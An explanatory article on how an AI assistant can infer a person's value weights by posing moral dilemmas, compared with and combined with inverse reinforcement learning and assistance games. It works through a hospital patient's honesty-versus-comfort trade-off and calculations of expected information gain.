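# Learning Another Agent's Values by Posing Moral Dilemmas

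## What a dilemma can reveal about values

An artificial agent (the asker) can learn what a person or another AI system (the respondent) values by posing moral dilemmas. The asker describes a situation in which two things the respondent values favour different actions, asks which action the respondent would choose, and infers from the answer which of the two matters more to the respondent. The usual alternative is to infer the respondent's values from observed behaviour, which requires no questions but depends on the respondent happening to face choices that reveal those values.

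Here, a value is anything the respondent treats as worth having or protecting, such as honesty, privacy or freedom from pain. Values come in degrees, so one reply can be more honest than another. A norm is a rule about what to do or not do, such as "repay your debts". Two norms conflict when both apply to a situation and no available action satisfies both. The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* comes from Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. The norm of repaying debts conflicts with the norm of protecting people from harm.

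### Two senses of the word

Many philosophers would not call Plato's case a dilemma. In the strict sense, an agent faces a moral dilemma when they ought to do each of two actions, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case fails the last condition, since keeping a weapon from a deranged man plainly matters more than repaying him promptly. Jean-Paul Sartre's student comes closer. His brother died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wants to join the fight, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. Philosophers disagree about whether any case meets the strict definition. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow such dilemmas, and those who side with them can reply that one of the student's duties prevails and he merely does not know which.

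An asker does not need to settle that dispute. Researchers who study preference elicitation, or learning people's preferences by asking them, use "dilemma" loosely for any choice that forces a trade-off between values. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) discuss a study in which people decide which of two patients should receive the one available kidney. They write that the choice can pose a dilemma "when different features favor different patients". For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values behind each action. In one, a friend has gone to great trouble over a dinner but serves a dish the guest dislikes. The guest can eat it out of respect for the friend's care or decline it out of honesty.

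The looser sense also serves the purpose better. One of the strongest candidates for a strict dilemma is the scene in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Her answer would reveal nothing about how she weighs one value against another, because she has the same duty to each child. Plato's easy case at least involves two different values, but it is a weak question because almost everyone answers it the same way.

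### The patient and the scan

Suppose an AI assistant on a hospital ward answers a patient's questions between doctors' visits. The patient values both honesty about their condition and being spared distress. The assistant (the asker) needs to know how this patient (the respondent) weighs one against the other.

Suppose an evening scan comes back clear. Telling the patient at once is honest and kind, since it ends the worry. The patient would want to hear the news, but so would a patient who cared only about honesty, or one who cared only about peace of mind, so we can't tell these people apart by their choice. Designers of market surveys avoid this kind of question too. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, require that neither product in a question dominate the other, because a respondent who picks the dominating product gives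 no information.

Now suppose the scan shows a small shadow, probably harmless, and the specialist who can interpret it arrives at nine the next morning. At ten in the evening, the patient asks whether anything turned up. The assistant can mention the shadow, which is honest but will probably keep the patient awake. Or it can reply that the specialist will go through the results in the morning, which protects the patient's sleep but withholds something. The assistant can find out beforehand what the patient would want by posing the case as a hypothetical on the day the patient arrives. Either answer is evidence of how the patient weighs the two values.

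A single dilemma can reveal some of a respondent's values but not others. In one of the kidney comparisons that Keswani and colleagues reproduce, Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years; Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life, so the respondent's choice does not show how much weight they give to life-years. Choosing Patient A also does not show whether the dependents or the longer wait was the reason. Finding out takes another question in which only one of them varies.

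### Scoring the options

To get from answers to estimates, the asker needs a model of how values produce choices. The basic one gives each value a weight, a number for how much it counts when it conflicts with others. It describes each option by its features, which here record how far the option serves each value. An option's score is the sum of weight times feature:

score = (weight of value 1 × feature 1) + (weight of value 2 × feature 2) + …

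H is the patient's weight on honesty, and D is the patient's weight on being spared distress. In the case of the shadow, telling tonight serves honesty fully but spares no distress, so it scores H. Waiting does the reverse and scores D. Telling therefore leads by H − D, which is positive only if the patient gives honesty more weight. With the clear scan, telling scores H + D and silence scores 0, so telling leads whenever both weights are positive.

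A simple ranking of values would be easier to learn than weights, but Ross argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no fixed ranking gets all the cases right. Preventing harm usually beats keeping a promise, but a slight harm may not outweigh a very important promise. Weights allow for this because the features vary with how much is at stake. A feature can also record whether an option breaks a rule, so scoring options this way does not commit anyone to utilitarianism. Keswani and colleagues make this point with the example of a respondent who counts a patient's past misbehaviour, though they doubt that a plain weighted sum captures all moral judgment.

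*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the linear model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. It describes the people and animals in each scene using abstract features such as "old" or "doctor", and estimates how much weight each visitor gave each feature.

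People do not choose the higher-scoring option every time. Some of the variation in answers, the response noise, reflects fatigue, distraction or a close call, with no difference in values behind it. The standard way to allow for noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Preference Construction* (2025) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It makes the probability of choosing option A over option B rise smoothly with A's lead in score:

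P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

A lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Kim and colleagues found some support for the idea that a small lead makes for a hard choice. They fitted weights to 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors and compared the model's probabilities with response times. Visitors answered faster when the model gave one choice a probability near 100%, and slower when it gave both choices a probability near 50%. The response times weren't used in the fitting, so the match is a real test of the idea, though a weaker test of whether the weights are right.

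Doubling every weight in the formula leaves the respondent's priorities unchanged but doubles every lead, which makes the predicted choices more consistent. The weights therefore represent both priorities, through their ratios, and reliability, through their overall size. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a study of robots that learn household tasks from people, separates the two by capping the overall size of the weights and representing reliability with a separate number for each feature. A value of zero means that the person paid no attention to that feature. If the two options match on every feature the person did attend to, the answer provides no information.

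### Turning answers into belief

The asker holds a belief about the weights, in the form of a probability distribution over the values they might take. The distribution is called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. The update is simplest to follow in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the answer under hypothesis 1 ÷ probability of the answer under hypothesis 2)

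Suppose the assistant considers just two hypotheses about the patient. Under "honesty first", H = 2 and D = 1. Under "comfort first", H = 1 and D = 2. The assistant starts with odds of 1 to 1 and poses the case of the shadow. The patient asks to be told tonight. This answer had a probability of 73% under "honesty first", where telling leads by 1, and 27% under "comfort first", where it trails by 1. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.7, so the odds are now 2.7 to 1 in favour of "honesty first", a probability of 73%.

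If a second dilemma with the same stakes gets the same kind of answer, the odds rise again, to 7.4 to 1, or 88%. If it gets the opposite answer, they return to even. The assistant can't learn which patient it has by asking about clear scans, however often it asks, because telling has a lead of 3 and a probability of 95% under both hypotheses, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Multiplying like this assumes that each answer is independent of the others once the weights are fixed. A patient who repeats an earlier answer to stay consistent breaks this assumption, and the assistant would become too confident.

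A real asker considers a continuous range of weights instead of two hypotheses, but the principle is the same. *Preference Construction* gives two reasons for keeping a distribution over weights rather than a single best guess. A distribution avoids an arbitrary choice among the many sets of weights that fit the answers so far. It also tolerates mistakes, because a set of weights that conflicts with one answer becomes less probable but isn't ruled out.

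The prior can come from other people. Kim and colleagues used the first eight of each visitor's thirteen answers to predict the other five. Their main model treated each person's weights as a variation on a shared group average, and its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 visitors. A version that estimated each visitor's weights independently did not improve. The hospital assistant would start with an estimate based on earlier patients' answers and correct it using this patient's own.

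### The procedure

Medicine is also where one of the early complete versions of the method appeared. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, wanted to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. Clinicians had often applied one set of values to every patient, which led to a uniform recommendation that all women over 35 take a test. But the tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and in the model that Chajewska and colleagues analysed, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman regarded a miscarriage and how she regarded having a child with Down's syndrome. Their program therefore questioned each woman individually. Its cycle, in the terms used here, has five steps:

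1. Represent the belief as a probability distribution over the respondent's value weights.
2. Choose or write a dilemma whose answer should be informative. A common yardstick is expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the asker's uncertainty, in bits.
3. Ask the respondent.
4. Update the belief on the answer.
5. Stop if the belief is good enough to act on. Otherwise return to step 2.

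How precisely the asker needs to know the weights depends on the decision ahead. For each set of values the woman might still hold, Chajewska and colleagues' program calculated how much worse off its current recommendation would leave her than the one best suited to those values. It stopped asking questions when the average of these losses fell below a threshold. The asker can therefore finish while still quite unsure of the weights. If the assistant should mention the shadow tonight whether honesty counts twice or five times as much as distress, finding out which would not help with that decision.

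### Where the method comes from

Market researchers developed much of this methodology. In conjoint analysis, people compare products that differ on several attributes, and analysts estimate the weight of each attribute. Adaptive versions choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. Dahan, Hauser and colleagues, in *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, call one of these, adaptive conjoint analysis, the dominant method until recently. In 2004, Toubia and colleagues followed with questions that cut the set of still-possible weights roughly in half. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, applied conjoint analysis to 39.61 million moral decisions collected through a website from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 unavoidable accidents that varied nine factors, including age, number of lives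 and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These are population averages, and an individual patient may share none of them. Awad did connect the work to care, telling Inside Science that robot caregivers may have to trade off safety, privacy and autonomy.

Researchers reached the same idea through concerns about advanced AI. In *Value Learning*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, joaolkf and RogerDearnaley credit Daniel Dewey with proposing in 2011 that an agent should hold a pool of possible goals, each with a probability, instead of one goal fixed in advance. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) added that training examples always leave some matters open, so a safe learner would have to notice these and "query the operators about these ambiguities".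 Soares was not confident that it would notice the right ones. A machine learning from examples of happy people might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether the people need brains until long after its programmers had lost interest.

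## Deciding whether to ask, to watch, or to do both

The hospital assistant could learn a good deal about its patient without posing any dilemmas. Over two days on the ward, it might see the patient send back a cold meal, ask a nurse to repeat a blood pressure reading, and leave a letter from the laboratory unopened until the grandchildren have gone home. Each is a demonstration, a record of the respondent's behavior from which an observer can infer values. The standard method for doing this is inverse reinforcement learning.

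### From behaviour to value weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward is a weighted sum of values, finding it means finding the value weights. A typical version has four steps:

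1. List the actions open to the respondent in each situation and describe each one by its features.
2. Take a candidate set of weights and work out how someone with those weights would act. The usual assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(score), which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to any number.
3. Calculate how probable the respondent's actual behaviour was under those weights.
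4. Repeat for other candidates, and shift belief towards the weights that made the behaviour most probable.

Step 2 takes the most work, because people act with later events in mind. A patient who refuses a sleeping pill at nine may want to be awake for a phone call at ten, so the score has to cover the whole evening.

### Why many weightings fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell already saw the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. They called this degeneracy. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), give three reasons for it. Someone who cared about nothing could act in any way, so total indifference is consistent with any observed behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged. The observed behaviour may also be the best available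 under two quite different sets of weights.

Allowing for response noise helps rule out indifference, since an indifferent patient would choose at random and a real one doesn't. It also gives the weights a scale. But it can't separate two sets of weights that predict the same behaviour, and neither can more data of the same kind. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that within one fixed environment, some parts of a reward function can't be inferred from behaviour, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

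Failing to distinguish two sets of values by watching is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a learner that only wants to know the best course of action can use any reward function that recommends the same course as the true one. As long as every scan comes back clear, the assistant can serve an "honesty first" patient and a "comfort first" patient in the same way. But when a scan shows a shadow, the two sets of weights recommend different replies, and nothing in the record favours either.

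Behavior can also be hard to interpret because the person may not have been paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not mind how close it gets, or may have had too much else to think about. In the paper's model, the demonstrations would look the same whether the person gave zero weight to the distance from the laptop or paid no attention to it. Similarly, the patient may have left the letter unopened to put off bad news, or because their reading glasses were at home.

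### Fifty observations or two questions

Demonstrations can show how a respondent weighs two values only if the values conflict while someone is watching. Merker and colleagues point out that some features stay constant during teaching, come up rarely, or are hard to exercise. Conflicts between norms are plausibly like this. Most of what a patient does in a day, such as eating breakfast or asking when the doctor will come, involves no conflict between values.

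People also avoid situations where their values conflict. A patient who dreads bad news may stop asking about results, and someone who hates both lying and hurting people may avoid a friend who wants an opinion on their first novel. Those who find a conflict most painful may leave the least evidence of how they would resolve it. The avoidance is some evidence, but it is hard to interpret, because a patient who never asks about results may just assume that no news is good news.

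Suppose the assistant starts at even odds between "honesty first" and "comfort first", then watches the patient face a conflict between the two, such as whether to open a worrying letter before bed. Suppose also that people act against their priorities in 10% of such cases. The patient's choice is then 90% likely under one hypothesis and 10% likely under the other, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 9. Watching the patient eat breakfast leaves the odds unchanged, just as asking about a clear scan did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state the same rule for any action that is equally likely under two goals.

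If 2% of the situations the assistant observes contain a conflict, fifty observations will include one useful case on average, and about 36% of the time they will include none.

A hypothetical dilemma contains a conflict by design. The patient's answer is probably a less reliable guide than real conduct, so suppose it is wrong 25% of the time. One answer then multiplies the odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and two answers that agree multiply them by 9. Two questions can therefore provide as much evidence as the one real conflict the assistant would expect to see in fifty observations. But at this error rate, two answers disagree 37.5% of the time, which returns the odds to even. All these rates are invented, and the case for asking depends on them. If half of what the assistant saw involved a conflict, watching would be quicker.

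The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent. Suppose instead that one patient in four consistently misjudges how they will feel at night. Some of these patients feel brave on the day they arrive and ask for all news, though they would not want it that night. Others ask to be spared news that they would insist on hearing. Each such patient's hypothetical answers are all wrong in the same direction. The first answer still multiplies the odds by 3, but later answers are bound to agree with it and leave the odds unchanged. After five matching answers, an assistant that assumed independence would put the odds at 243 to 1 (99.6%), when the correct odds are still 3 to 1 (75%).

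A bias that affects everyone is worse. If bravado led every patient to ask for the truth, the request would be no more informative than watching the patient eat breakfast. Asking more hypothetical questions can't correct this, but observing a single choice in a real conflict can, provided that its errors have a different cause. If that choice agreed with the patient's answers, the odds would rise from 3:1 to 27:1. We can only learn how large such a bias is by comparing hypothetical choices with real ones.

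A learner can also combine watching and asking by choosing the circumstances in which the respondent acts. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick which of several environments the expert will demonstrate in. It first goes through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each further demonstration in the environment where it expects to learn most about the parts still in doubt. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the weight of an object is easy. A hospital can't arrange a frightening scan to find out how a patient will react, so there the learner has to vary the circumstances in words, by posing hypothetical dilemmas.

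### What demonstrations do better

Watching shows how people act when they have to face the consequences. A patient who opens a medical letter at bedtime has to live with its contents until morning, so they are less likely to open it out of bravado. Watching also interferes less than asking. A question about shadows on scans may give the patient a new worry, whereas an observer can leave the patient's day unchanged.

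But real conduct isn't always a good guide to what someone wants from an assistant. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about how people behave as a specification of how an AI system ought to behave. A patient who lies to their daughter about a diagnosis may be ashamed of it and not want the assistant to learn from the example. Dilemmas have an advantage here because the asker can use one to ask what the patient would want the assistant to do. The paper's other objection, which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, applies just as much to dilemmas. If some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale, then there is no true set of weights for either method to find. An asker can still use weights to predict what a respondent will ask for, but if the predictions keep failing, it should take that as a sign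 that the weights are the wrong description.

The greatest advantage of demonstrations is that they can reveal values the asker never thought to ask about. An asker can only pose conflicts between values already on its list. For example, watching the patient phone their daughter after every consultation might reveal that they care a great deal about her hearing any news first, which no number of questions about honesty and distress would bring out.

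Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) tested an early method for combining demonstrated norms with active queries, called MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning). The program first uses inverse reinforcement learning to turn each demonstrator's behaviour into a separate reward function. To learn how to weigh these reward functions against each other, it then shows an expert two examples of its own behaviour, and the expert picks the better one. The program uses each choice to update a distribution over the weights with the Bradley-Terry model.

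One test took place in a simulated grid where an agent could deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, but lacked the time to do everything. The grid also contained vases that broke when the agent stepped on them. Two simulated demonstrators walked around the vases, one while helping people and the other while cleaning. Peschl and colleagues then gave the program 25 answers based only on how much delivering, helping and cleaning each example contained. The agent learned a wide range of trade-offs between the three goals. With suitable priorities it also left the vases intact, though none of the answers were based on them. It broke more vases when delivery had a high priority, because the hand-written reward for delivery did not depend on whether vases broke.

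Peschl and colleagues also trained a second program on comparisons alone, with answers that favoured results close to MORAL's. Under two of the three sets of priorities they tested, it did not learn to avoid breaking vases. They suspect that examples with few broken vases seldom came up in its questions. A learner that draws its questions from its own experience can only ask about what it has encountered, so it has the same difficulty with rare conflicts as a learner that watches.

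In another test, the expert's answers favoured whichever example broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both demonstrators had avoided vases and no mixture of their two reward functions could reward breaking more. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious answers. It works only if the demonstrations are sound, and it also limits what honest respondents can teach the agent. If every nurse that the assistant learned from softened bad news, a patient who wanted to hear it plainly could not teach the assistant this by answering questions about other trade-offs.

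Splitting the work between demonstrations and questions also reduced the number of questions needed. In a simpler grid, where the agent had to rescue six lost people and also spend time putting out a fire, MORAL used 50 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. It saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps on the fire. The program that learned from comparisons alone used 1,000 of them and saved 5.62 people, but spent only 12 steps on the fire. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured MORAL, which also had the demonstrations and a ready-made reward for firefighting. A program, not a person, supplied every demonstration and answer. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely.

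### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

The general argument for both asking and watching is that they leave different things ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that one kind of data about a reward may resolve ambiguity that another leaves. An asker can use this only if it knows what its demonstrations leave ambiguous.

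*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a way for a robot to find the features it is unsure about. A feature's value tends to vary less across demonstrations when people attend to it than when they neglect it. The robot compares the variation it observes with the variation in two kinds of simulated behaviour, one that pursues the feature and one that does not. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

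This hands the task back to someone who has already struggled with it. In the later *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. The robot sorts the features into three groups before its first question, and its prior treats each group differently:

- For features that the demonstrations covered well, it keeps what it learned from them.
- For relevant features that they covered poorly, it discards the estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible.
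- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it assumes a weight close to zero.

After this, the robot picks the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative about the weights. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly covered features, so the two movements differ mainly in those, and the robot needs no special rule for choosing questions. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

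In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each run began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features. Merker and colleagues compared their prior with the standard approach, which takes the belief left by the demonstrations at face value. They took the movements that the learned weights ranked highest and scored them using the true weights. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior did 13.0% better on average after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction in which the utensil pointed. A version that only discounted the irrelevant features gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence. The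 standard robot had to use its first questions to correct what it had wrongly learned.

They then tested the method on 12 people, using the coffee scene. Each participant tried both priors, each with and without the explanatory sentence, and answered ten questions on each of two tasks per combination. The new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and each helped more when the other was present (p = 0.002). With an explanation, participants found the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and reported a lower workload. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference.

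The effects are large for so few people, but the study tested only part of the method. Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot's goals were, so the study measured how well people convey assigned priorities rather than reveal their own. The robot also received the correct grouping of features in every condition. In practice it would have to work out the grouping itself, and mistakes in the grouping affect later learning. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly marked a well-covered feature as neglected started at a disadvantage because it had discarded good evidence and needed answers to replace it. Merker and colleagues also note that they tested only tabletop tasks with few relevant features.

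The researchers expected comparisons to take less effort than further demonstrations, and checked this against workload ratings from 12 different people who had guided a robot's arm by hand in the earlier study. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, which was not a statistically significant difference, and without the physical part the scores were close, at 20.1 and 22.7. Being watched takes a patient no effort, so answering dilemmas instead would not save any physical work. These results therefore give little reason to think that moral questions would be less tiring than being watched.

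The explanations can also make it harder to learn trade-offs, which matter in dilemmas. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the simulated robots that gave explanations improved quickly and then got worse. The person's answers concerned only the neglected feature, so they didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. An assistant that asks a patient to think only about distress will learn that the patient dislikes distress, but it has to include honesty in the question to learn how the patient weighs the two.

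The assistant may have seen enough to know that the patient wants pain relief promptly and dislikes visits before nine, and it can keep those estimates. If it has never seen honesty and comfort conflict, it has no variation to measure, but it can check whether any observation was more or less probable under "honesty first" than under "comfort first". If none was, its belief about that trade-off comes entirely from its prior, so it should pose a dilemma about it.

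### Asking as one action among others

In the methods covered so far, a designer arranges watching and asking as separate stages in advance, but in an assistance game the assistant decides when to do each. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant does well only if the person's actual goal is met, so it has a reason to learn that goal. It can watch, ask if the game allows it, or try something and see whether the person objects. Researchers also call the framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the name Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it in 2016.

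Agents can learn to ask without being programmed to. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents to collect one of two kinds of object in a small grid, and told only one agent which kind. The other learned to infer the target from its partner's movements and, where appropriate, to ask through its own movements. In a version that penalised the informed agent for moving, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the informed agent alone.

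These early games had only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant predicts both the goal and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated builder, it cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it cannot ask questions in words and relies on watching the player and being corrected. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

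Watching can fail to reveal what a person wants, even when the person acts flawlessly. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot add the last two blocks to a structure. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone who wants the first shape will always start at the side, but someone who wants the second will do so half the time. Seeing the person place a block at the side therefore at most doubles the odds of the first shape. If the person wants the first shape but the robot initially gave it a 20% probability, the robot raises that to only 33%, puts its own block on top, and completes the wrong structure.

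The person can get past this limit by acting to teach. They place a block at the side only if they want the first shape, and on top if they want the second. A robot that expects this can be nearly certain which one they want after one move. Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends more on its assumptions about the person, who may not be teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still gives the person more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do. Answering a dilemma avoids some of this uncertainty, since both sides know the answer is meant to inform.

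There are also theoretical limits on what an assistant can achieve when it learns only from a person's actions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the assistant sees the person's actions but not the preference behind them. They give the first efficient algorithms with which the two provably learn to cooperate, earning in the long run at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. This is a worst case, and part of the difficulty is that the person's actions have to get the work done as well as convey the preference, while an answer to a question only has to convey the preference.

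Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat asking a question as one of the actions an assistant built on a language model can choose. At each turn, their program generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's replies to a possible question, and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the expected benefit of asking, minus a penalty for the question, exceeds the expected benefit of acting at once. On simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this calculation well. On a separate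 test with ambiguous questions, they generally sought fewer clarifications when they had more time to reason. Language models played all the users, so the reduction in questions may differ with people.

In that second test, some simulated users could correct the assistant after it had acted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their program asked fewer questions in those cases, because mistakes were easy to correct. The hospital assistant can sometimes rely on correction too. If it opens the blinds too early, the patient will say so, and it can do better the next day. But once it tells the patient there is a shadow on the scan, it can't take the news back, and if the patient learns in the morning that the assistant withheld it, that may permanently damage their trust. The assistant has a strong reason to ask beforehand when a mistake is this hard to undo.

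## Choosing the most informative next dilemma

Once the assistant has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. It could vary the case of the shadow by changing how alarming the scan looks, how long the patient must wait for the specialist, or whether the comforting reply is evasive or a lie. A patient will put up with only a few questions, so each one should reveal as much as possible about the weights.

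### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Suppose the assistant scales the patient's weights on honesty and on being spared distress so that they add up to 1. A patient who gives honesty 0.6 then gives 0.4 to being spared distress. The assistant considers four values for the honesty weight equally likely: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

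entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. The assistant's four equally likely hypotheses have 2 bits, and a belief that is certain has none. Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce this uncertainty on average:

expected information gain = entropy of the belief now − average entropy of the belief after the answer

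*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley and uses it to train language models to play Twenty Questions.

To apply the formula directly, the asker has to imagine every possible answer to every candidate question and work out the posterior each time. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid most of that work with a second form, which always gives the same number:

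expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the weights were known

The two forms are equal because the answer provides exactly as much information about the weights as the weights provide about the answer. In the second form, the first term is the asker's uncertainty about what the respondent will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the asker knew the weights, which is the response noise. With only two possible answers, both terms are easy to calculate. If the weights vary continuously, the asker can average over a sample of weights drawn from its belief.

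### Five questions compared

In the original case of the shadow, honesty and comfort are equally at stake. Patients with an honesty weight of 0.6 or 0.8 want to be told tonight, and those with 0.2 or 0.4 would rather wait. If the patient instead asks outright whether the scan was clear, and the only comforting reply is a false yes, more honesty is at stake. Patients with a weight of 0.4 then also want the truth, and only those with 0.2 prefer the lie. The table shows what the assistant can expect to learn, depending on how often patients answer against their own weights.

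| Dilemma | Hypotheses that favour telling | Error rate | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 4 of 4 | 10% | 0 bits |
| Shadow, evasive reply | 2 of 4 | 0% | 1 bit |
| Shadow, evasive reply | 2 of 4 | 10% | 0.531 bits |
| Shadow, evasive reply | 2 of 4 | 25% | 0.189 bits |
| Shadow, outright lie | 3 of 4 | 10% | 0.412 bits |

With the clear scan, an odd answer is just noise, so the two terms cancel. In the next three rows, the answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. A 10% error rate accounts for 0.469 bits of that and a 25% error rate for 0.811, and the assistant gains the rest. For the outright lie, the assistant expects the patient to ask for the truth with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The answer therefore has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves a gain of 0.412 bits.

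The first form gives the same results. Suppose the patient says "tell me" to the evasive version, and the error rate is 10%. The four hypotheses then have probabilities of 5%, 5%, 45% and 45%. The entropy of this belief is 1.469 bits, which is 0.531 bits less than before.

### Why the closest call is often the wrong question

Patients may well find the evasive version harder to answer than the outright lie. If they make errors 25% of the time on the evasive version and 10% on the lie, the question about the lie is more than twice as informative, even though the assistant can already guess its answer 70% of the time. The evasive version, where the assistant considers both answers equally likely, is the better question only if its error rate stays below about 14%. Real error rates fall on both sides of that threshold. In the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues discuss, people departed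 from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons. Their answers also seemed to vary more when they found the comparison difficult.

A dilemma can be a close call for the asker, who can't predict the answer, or for the respondent, who can hardly choose. The asker wants a dilemma whose answer it can't predict but which the respondent can decide without much difficulty.

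Robotics researchers ran into this problem when they taught robots from people's comparisons. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. If the robot tries to halve the range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

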